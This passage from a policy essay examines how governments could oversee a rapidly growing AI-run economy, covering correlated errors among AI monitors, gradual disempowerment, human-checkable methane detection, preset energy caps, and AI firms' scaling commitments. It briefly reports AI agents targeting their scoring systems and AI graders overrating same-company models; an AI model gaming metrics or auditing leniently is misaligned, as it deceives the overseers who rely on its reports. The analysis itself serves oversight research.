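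Buying AI systems from different suppliers may not do much to keep regulators from missing the same violations. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies that chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a connection. They also simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Environmental agencies using different AI systems could similarly overlook the same factory.

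These tests used exam questions and CVs, so they don't show how often different methane detectors make the same mistakes. But UNEP's models for different instruments learned from images labelled by the agency's analysts. If the analysts consistently misread one kind of terrain, all the models could repeat the error.

The problem gets worse if one company supplies both the AI that monitors and the AI being monitored. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the answers of others, and the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. An AI auditor might be just as lenient toward a factory run by a system from its own developer, without any intent to deceive. Google's Gemini model powers Britain's Extract tool, and Google also builds data centres that need planning permission. Google Cloud and Nvidia support the research programme behind *Methane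 Detection On Board Satellites from Unorthorectified Imagery* (2026). UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) lists Google.org and the Bezos Earth Fund among its donors, along with the European Commission and four governments. These ties are not evidence of interference, but they mean that a regulator could come to depend on companies whose growth it may one day have to stop.

Finally, an indicator can stay good while the thing it measures gets worse. Many American air monitors used to take readings only one day in six, on a published schedule. Eric Zou (2021) used satellite data to show that particle pollution was 1.6% lower on days when the monitors were running. China's automatic monitors ran all the time, so in 2016 officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into some of them. In tests in 2026, AI agents also sometimes targeted the scoring system instead of doing the task they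 had been set. An AI regulator judged by a pollution index might find it easier to improve the index than to reduce pollution.

### Whether the state would still want to act

The discussion of these failures has assumed a government that wants its regulators to succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption. It argues that states serve people partly because of elections but largely because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI did all of this instead, governments would have less reason to look after the public, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

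The argument applies to habitability. Polluted air makes workers ill, which costs today's governments money. In the United States, more than four-fifths of federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls. A government that got its revenue from automated factories would lose little when people fell ill but a great deal if the factories closed.

Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their citizens. This evidence is suggestive at best, because political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic, and several oil states spend heavily on their citizens.

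The paper also explains why governments would hand over power voluntarily. Rival states would be doing the same, and AI officials wouldn't form factions or take bribes. They could also put new regulations into effect almost instantly, which is the main attraction of automated oversight. But their decisions might become too complicated for people to review without relying on more AI.

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind Forethought's estimate of robot doubling times, replied in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the story need either AI that doesn't do what people want or power concentrated in a few people. Those few would still need air and food. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would hear about the danger, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He also thinks that handing decisions to AI that shared human aims could be a very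 good outcome, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

Davidson asked for concrete examples of strong incentives to harm people, and suggested heavy emissions as one. An industrial explosion provides that example. He also argued that a gradual problem would leave time to understand it and respond, but this is less reassuring for physical damage if the economy doubles as fast as he estimates.

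One answer to Davidson is that formal power can become ceremonial. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend the money. The comparison is imperfect because English kings gave up their power only after a civil war, an execution and a revolution, all of which were highly visible.

The two sides also disagree about whether advice solves problems of cooperation. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, one of the paper's co-authors claimed that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might not be able to stop an arms race between their owners. The co-author was unsure, and said it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter, which nobody has tested at the scale of governments.

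The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as public protest, political conflict and changes of mind. He expects people to react to the prospect of powerful AI before it arrives. The opposition to data centres in Texas and Memphis fits his argument, though so far it has delayed particular projects without halting the industry's growth.

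### Checking whether people could still detect harm themselves

Independent detection means that people could find a harm, prove it and stop it even if the AI systems they were watching misled them. Five questions test whether an agency still has this ability:

- Do people control the instruments, including the power to point them somewhere new?
- Can outsiders get the raw readings, and not only the conclusions that software draws from them?
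- Do analysts regularly repeat some of the work without AI?
- Are there enough trained staff to carry on if the AI failed?
- Can somebody legally halt an operation on the strength of what they find?

Methane monitoring does well on instruments because no single company or government could switch them all off. According to Carbon Mapper (2026), a non-profit organisation that maps emissions, UNEP draws on over 35 satellites, many of which belong to public space agencies in different countries. But the public satellites Sentinel-2 and Landsat can detect only leaks above about a tonne an hour. Carbon Mapper's data come from Planet Labs' Tanager satellite, which can detect leaks about a tenth that size, so people would find fewer small leaks if the company withdrew.

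Anyone can download the raw Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, and UNEP has published important datasets and code. The IEA's *Recent insights from methane emissions studies* also describes a system that uses a different satellite instrument, TROPOMI, to estimate total methane emissions from each 25 by 25 km square. If that total were far higher than the plumes could explain, people would know that something was missing.

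New technology could weaken this access. Researchers are developing AI that would look for methane on board the satellite, which would save time. If a satellite sent down only its alerts, nobody could go back through the images, as NASA did with its ozone readings, to find something the software wasn't looking for.

The most convincing test of UNEP's model used methane released at known rates instead of labels. Stanford researchers released the gas while satellites passed overhead, and Mateo-Garcia and colleagues ran the model on the images. It detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour but only five of 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes. Repeating these releases is expensive, but checking a random sample of images by hand is cheap. The system processes about 50,000 images a month, and one analyst could examine 1% of them in about a week, including images in which the model found no plume. After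 a year, the sample would contain roughly 250 plumes, enough to estimate the share that the model misses to within about five percentage points.

Sampling has another advantage in a fast-growing economy. UNEP now checks every detection, so the work for its five analysts would double whenever the number of leaking sites did. After 6.6 doublings, UNEP would need nearly 500 analysts. The accuracy of a random sample depends on how many images people examine, not on how many exist, so a small team could keep checking the AI however large the industry became. A sample reveals common mistakes, but it would probably miss a single factory releasing something new and dangerous.

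Staffing is a weaker point because, without AI, the five analysts would have to look through about 22 times as many images to find the same number of plumes. They could keep watching the worst known sites, but they couldn't search for new ones. To replace the AI for long, UNEP would have to keep dozens of people in practice at a job that software normally does.

The system does worst on authority. UNEP can tell a government about a leak but can't order anyone to repair it, and most of its alerts go unanswered. National regulators have more power. EU law has required oil and gas companies to find and repair leaks since 2024, and Down To Earth calls UNEP's methane observatory the backbone of that regulation. Also in 2024, the United States adopted a rule that would require companies to start investigating within five days when an approved outside observer reported a very large leak. In 2025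 the EPA postponed that programme until 2027.

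## Setting limits on resource use before growth starts

UNEP can find a methane leak within days, but it has no power to make anyone repair it. Before an industrial explosion, lawmakers could fill that gap with a preset cap, a limit on total resource use or emissions set before growth reaches it. Reactive regulation starts only after someone observes a harm, so governments have to draft, vote on and defend a rule while the economy keeps doubling.

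Agreeing on a cap before growth starts takes as much debate as agreeing on one afterward, but officials can spend 15 years on it, as they did on CFCs, without using up any of the response window. Once growth begins, they only have to take measurements and enforce the cap. In the central case, a government that needs two years to find the cause of a change and 3.4 years to pass a typical EU law has 1.2 years of the 6.6-year window left. A government that already has a cap, checks compliance once a year and can issue an emergency order has about five and a half years left.

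No published proposal appears to cap automated industry specifically. The nearest ones limit the AI models that might run it.

### What to limit

A good quantity to cap rises in step with the damage and is hard for companies to hide or redefine.

| Quantity | What the cap would prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Overheating, and indirectly much other damage | Treats a solar farm and a fusion plant alike |
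| Heat added to the planet | Overheating | Regulators must calculate it for each energy source |
| Emissions | Harm from the listed substances | Misses any substance that nobody has listed |
| Land | Loss of farmland and habitat | Misses pollution and heat from compact plants |
| Factories that build factories | The growth itself | Hard to define |

Limiting the number of self-building factories would address the cause most directly, but companies could get around the limit. In Binder's model, growth comes from some 400 industries supplying one another, not from any single building copying itself, so a company could divide the work among sites that each make only parts. It could also build one enormous factory instead of 100 small ones.

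A cap on resource use that covered only automated industry would have a similar loophole, because a company could avoid it by keeping one human employee in each factory. A cap on the whole economy's resource use would remove the need to define automated industry, but it would also restrict ordinary factories.

Energy use is probably the best general quantity to limit. Every machine needs energy, meters already record most of it, and a joule is the same in every country. A heat cap would be fairer to energy sources that add less heat. Solar panels in the desert add less than half as much heat per unit of electricity as nuclear power stations, so industry could use more than twice as much solar electricity as nuclear electricity under the same cap.

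A limit on carbon dioxide needs to cover the total ever released, because the gas accumulates. A budget of 1,000 billion tonnes, which would add about 0.45 °C of warming, would last 26 years at today's emissions. If emissions doubled every year, it would last a little over four years.

### Setting the level

Suppose companies ignore the cap and keep growing. People then need enough time to discover the breach and stop it before the harm occurs. If that takes R years and the economy doubles every d years, it will double R/d times in the meantime. The highest safe cap is therefore

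cap = H × 2^(−R/d)

where H is the harmful level. With a ten-year response and a doubling time of 1.2 years, R/d is 8.3 doublings, so the cap must be about 1/320 of the harmful level. With a doubling time of 2.2 years it is 4.5 doublings, or about 1/23. These two doubling times come from Binder's model at emergency running, before and after people consume part of the output.

Converting the fractions into energy requires the harmful level of waste heat as a multiple of today's. For 6 K of warming, the simple equation in *Waste Heat and Habitability* gives a multiple of about 515. The IPCC's rate of warming gives about 200 for 6 K and about 33 for 1 K. The table gives the highest safe cap as a multiple of the energy the world uses now.

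| Harm to avoid | 10-year response, doubling in 1.2 years | 10-year response, doubling in 2.2 years | 1-year response, doubling in 1.2 years | 1-year response, doubling in 2.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K, simple equation | 1.6 | 22 | 289 | 376 |
| 6 K, IPCC's rate | 0.6 | 9 | 112 | 146 |
| 1 K, IPCC's rate | 0.1 | 1.4 | 18 | 24 |

A result below 1 means the world already uses more energy than the cap would allow. With a ten-year response and the faster doubling time, this is true for both of the more realistic thresholds. Even the cap of 1.6 would be awkward, since energy use growing at its normal 1% or 2% a year would reach it in roughly 25 to 50 years without an industrial explosion.

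If governments could respond within one year, and the harm to avoid were 6 K of warming, energy use could grow more than a hundredfold before reaching the cap. At the faster doubling time, each year that governments cut from their response time raises the safe cap by 78%. Companies that want a higher cap therefore have a reason to pay for better inspectors.

The calculation is most sensitive to the doubling time. If regulators assume a doubling time of 2.2 years and it turns out to be 1.2, a cap designed for a ten-year response is 14 times too high. A twofold error in H makes the cap wrong by only a factor of two.

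Lawmakers could limit speed instead of size. They could require that industry, at its current growth rate, always be at least R years away from the harmful level. If x is the present level, the fastest growth allowed is

r = ln(H/x)/R

If R is ten years and the harmful level, H, is 200 times today's level, the rule would at first let industry double every 1.3 years. At 20 times today's size, industry could double every three years, and at half of H, every ten. The rule would hardly affect the ordinary economy for a long time, but it keeps the harm ten years away only while companies obey it. If they broke the limit at half of H and doubled industry's size in 1.2 years, the harm would arrive in 1.2 years.

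### Who decides what is harmful

The best-known attempt to set environmental limits for the whole planet is the planetary boundaries framework, which Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues introduced in 2009. They identified nine processes that keep the Earth in the state in which civilisation developed, including those involving climate, fresh water, land use and the ozone layer, and proposed limits for most of them. In 2023 Katherine Richardson and colleagues found that people had exceeded six of the nine limits. In September 2025, scientists led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research raised the count to seven by adding ocean acidification.

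The limits include a safety margin. For carbon dioxide, the boundary is 350 parts per million, and the zone of high risk begins at about 450. The air now holds about 425. The level before industry was about 280, so people will have added 70 parts per million at the boundary and about 170 at the start of high risk, a difference of only 1.3 doublings. That margin might be enough when concentrations rise by less than 1% a year, but a cap for a fast-growing economy would need a much wider one.

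Critics at the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no global tipping point. Damage from fertiliser or water use depends on where it happens, so they considered a single worldwide limit arbitrary. The ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a similar objection to the biodiversity boundary in 2018. Rockström and his colleagues reply that the boundaries mark where risk starts to rise and were never meant to mark tipping points.

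The critics are right that the choice of number is partly a judgement about acceptable risk, but for a cap on automated industry, an error of a factor of two in H changes the answer by only one doubling. The framework's more serious limitation is that no authority enforces it. Countries have exceeded seven boundaries without automatic consequences.

### A cap or a tax

Many economists would rather tax a harmful activity than cap it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better. If a government knew everyone's costs, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. Because it doesn't, it can either set the price of polluting with a tax and guess how much companies will pollute, or limit pollution with a cap and guess the cost.

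Let q be the amount of pollution that companies avoid. Weitzman's measure of how much better a tax performs is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

σ² is the uncertainty about the cost of avoiding one more unit. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as companies avoid more. B″ is how quickly the benefit of avoiding one more unit changes, and it is negative because cleaning up already clean air helps less. A cap is better when Δ is negative, which happens when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs, as they do near a threshold where slightly more pollution does far more harm. In Weitzman's example, a rescue needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering the flights may be inefficient, but offering a price and hoping enough pilots accept could be disastrous.

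A cap also suits an automated economy because its factories would be nearly identical. Giving up the hundredth would cost about as much as giving up the first, so C″ would be close to zero. If B″ is −4, Δ is −1.5σ² when C″ is 1 and −195σ² when C″ is 0.1. A tax slightly below the profit from each factory would stop hardly any of them, and a tax slightly above it would stop nearly all.

Weitzman found that taxes do better than limits when many producers have unrelated costs, because a tax leaves the cleanup to whoever can do it most cheaply. This advantage disappears if the producers use similar technology, as factories run by the same software would. His formula assumes that the uncertainty about costs is small, so for an industrial explosion it is more reliable on which instrument is better than on how much better. He also pointed out that the choice between taxes and limits stops mattering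 if planners can adjust either one continually and companies respond at once. An AI-run tax office might come close to that, but it would need the legal power to change tax rates every few weeks.

Fishing is an exception. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) describe Weitzman's later finding that a tax on the catch works better than a quota when nobody knows how many young fish the stock will produce. Scarce fish are expensive to catch, so a taxed fleet stops early, but a fleet with a quota based on an overestimate keeps fishing. Rising costs would not limit industrial heat in the same way, because a warmer planet doesn't make the next factory much more expensive to build until the damage is severe.

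### Measurement and automatic consequences

A safe cap on resource use has to be lower when use is measured less often, because the economy grows between readings. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, it grows 78% between yearly readings and about 5% between monthly ones. At that rate, an error of a factor of 1.4 in a satellite estimate is equivalent to about seven months of growth.

Regulators also have to act on the reading. Ireland's limit on new grid connections didn't cover data centres that already had contracts, and their electricity use kept rising for years. A cap would need to count factories when owners apply to build them. Otherwise, factories under construction could push the total over the limit after regulators had stopped accepting new applications.

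The largest working example of a cap is the EU Emissions Trading System, which has covered carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry since 2005. Companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne they emit. The EU limits the number of allowances, lowers that limit each year, and lets companies trade them. A company that runs short pays a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and must still hand in the missing allowances the following year, so paying the fine doesn't exempt it from the cap.

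Emissions in the sectors covered by the EU Emissions Trading System have halved since 2005 and fell by 1.3% in 2025, according to Marine Link's *EU Emissions Trading System Sustains Downward Trend in Emissions* (2026). The European Commission says they are on track for a 62% cut by 2030.

The cap caused only part of this fall. The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands* reports that more wind and solar power and a switch from coal to gas contributed. In Germany, industrial emissions under the system fell by 5.5% in 2025, largely because the economy was weak, according to *European emissions trading*, a release from the German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that the system had prevented about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8% of the EU's total. The system has never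 had to hold back fast growth. The emissions it covers have fallen by about 3.4% a year on average, whereas an economy that doubles every 1.2 years grows by 78% a year.

A 2006 US law requires annual catch limits for most federally managed fish, with measures that take effect automatically when boats reach them, such as closing the season. By the end of 2023, 94% of the stocks with a known status were not subject to overfishing, and managers had rebuilt 50 stocks since 2000. In a worldwide comparison of more than 11,000 fisheries, Christopher Costello and colleagues (2008) found that those that divided a total limit into individual shares were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. Part of that gap may reflect existing differences between the fisheries that adopted shares and those that didn't.

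The strictest automatic consequence would be for factories to stop by default. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have described computer chips that run only while they hold a current licence. Factory controllers could work the same way, so growth would halt unless a regulator renewed their licences. But the licences would have to resist tampering by machines that could build their own controllers.

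### Changing the cap

Scientists will learn more after lawmakers set the cap, so it has to be adjustable. The Montreal Protocol is a good example. In 1990 its members voted that industrialised countries should end their use of the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Changes of this kind, called adjustments, bind every member six months after formal notice, without a new round of ratification. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Countries have since phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls.

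Adding a new chemical to the Protocol takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to cut hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate, and the amendment took effect in 2019. A four-year review cycle would also be much too slow for an automated economy. If output doubled every 1.2 years, it would grow tenfold between reviews, so reviews would be better timed to each doubling of output than to a fixed schedule.

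Canada's northern cod show what happens when politicians can easily raise a limit. In 1989, government scientists found that they had greatly overestimated the stock and advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set it at 235,000 tonnes, partly to protect jobs. The stock collapsed, and in July 1992 the government closed the fishery, which put about 30,000 people out of work. The commercial fishery didn't fully reopen until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

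A cap can also be too loose from the start. For 2005 to 2007, EU governments issued more emissions allowances than companies needed, and their price fell from about €30 to almost nothing. By 2013 companies held around 2 billion spare allowances, more than a year's emissions. The EU began withdrawing the surplus in 2019, 14 years after the system opened. The mistake did limited damage because emissions were falling anyway.

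### Whether commitments made in advance hold

A limit is only useful if people still obey it when obeying it means giving something up. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, informally tested this with its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system implicitly required the company to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures.

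The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required tests to leave a sixfold buffer, or about 2.6 doublings, below each dangerous level. In October 2024 the company replaced this fixed buffer with a general requirement to estimate future progress. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because the science of testing AI models was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

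In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic's models had also clearly approached some of the levels, but tests couldn't establish whether they had passed them. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to settle this question for biological weapons, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

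Competition was also a reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor. If all competitors with similar models have strong safety measures, it also promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

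The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote had always let the company loosen its safeguards in some circumstances. At first it could do so only in an extreme emergency, but the second version also allowed it whenever a rival was about to pass a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards. They add that the pledge gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a level, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep.

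The policy did work where compliance was manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in place, as it had promised, and it has kept them. But it dropped the promise that could have forced a pause after 29 months, before that promise had ever forced one. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. One company's voluntary policy is weak evidence about laws and treaties, which are harder to rewrite, but the pressures Anthropic described, unclear readings and rivals who don't stop, would affect governments too.

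Later in 2026, AI companies moved partly back towards limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called this substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on their successors. An economy that doubles every 1.2 years would complete about a tenth of a doubling in six weeks.

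OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closest to proposing a preset cap. In November 2026 he suggested that all AI developers commit to limits they would not cross until they had better ways to monitor AI behaviour, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better.

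Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the companies' scores aren't comparable. Anthropic divides each word into more pieces than OpenAI does, which lowers its models' scores and would make them look closer to the limit. Measuring energy use avoids this problem. A limit on AI models could prevent an industrial explosion if it stopped companies from developing AI that could run factories, but once such AI existed, the limit would not restrict the number of factories.

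### Objections

**Lost benefits.** Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A cap of 1.6 times today's energy use would rule that out unless industry became over six times more energy-efficient. A cap of ten times today's use would require a much smaller efficiency gain and still leave 4.3 doublings between the cap and 6 K of warming at the IPCC's rate. People would have 5.2 years to respond to a breach at the faster doubling time and 9.5 years at the slower one. Responding that quickly would be hard but possible for governments that had already passed the law. Lawmakers can also exempt particular uses, as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs in asthma inhalers.

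A cap on resource use that is too low prevents people from creating wealth for as long as it lasts, and one that is too high may fail to prevent the harm. The low cap is easier to correct. If scientists find that the planet can tolerate more, lawmakers can raise the limit and an economy that doubles every 1.2 years can catch up quickly, but if scientists find that it can tolerate less, people have to close factories they already depend on. This argues for starting low, although postponing growth for a decade could still mean deaths that a richer world would have prevented.

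Binder considers relocation the main reason why regulation won't stop an industrial explosion. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up, China would gain a far larger industrial base, and if both agreed, they would still have to stop every other country. He writes that the temptation would never fade and "someone would say yes."

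If countries with 95% of the world's industry stopped expanding it while the rest doubled theirs every 1.2 years, the rest would catch up in about five years. The Montreal Protocol discouraged countries from staying outside it by restricting trade with them, and the EU has begun charging importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement. But Binder argues that an automated sector would need nothing from the rest of the economy, so trade penalties would become less effective as it matured.

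Limits on resource use would work best at the start, when a country would still have to import chips, robots and machine tools from the few places that make them. Exporters could refuse to sell to countries that rejected the cap. Countries would also give up less by joining than Binder's argument implies. He describes countries that forbid the technology altogether, whereas a cap of ten times today's use would allow every member several years of rapid growth. Dividing that total between rich and poor countries would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation.

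The unreported production of CFC-11 shows that some companies will break a limit even when nearly all countries have accepted it. Power stations are harder to hide than a chemical plant, though, and a hidden sector has to grow before it matters. A sector that started at 1% of the cap and doubled every 1.2 years would take eight years to equal the cap. Annual inspections would leave time to find it, but a government that is hiding its own factories can refuse to let inspectors in.

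The more profitable growth becomes, the more pressure there will be to raise or repeal a limit on resource use. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit on American government debt almost 80 times since 1960, nearly always because the government was about to reach it. In 2022, during an energy crisis, the EU agreed to sell extra carbon allowances early to raise €20 billion.

Lawmakers can make repeal harder by requiring a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it, and by delaying any increase for several years. Neither measure would stop a government determined to withdraw. Members can leave the Montreal Protocol with one year's notice, for example, and an automated economy would nearly double in that time.

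A cap may last longer if people receive income from it. The EU's carbon auctions raised about €39 billion in 2024, mostly for national governments. If a state sold permits to use energy and paid the proceeds to its citizens, abolishing the cap would cost every voter some income. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and no governor has abolished it. But the dividend gives Alaskans a reason to want more drilling, and voters who received money from permit sales might ask for more permits.
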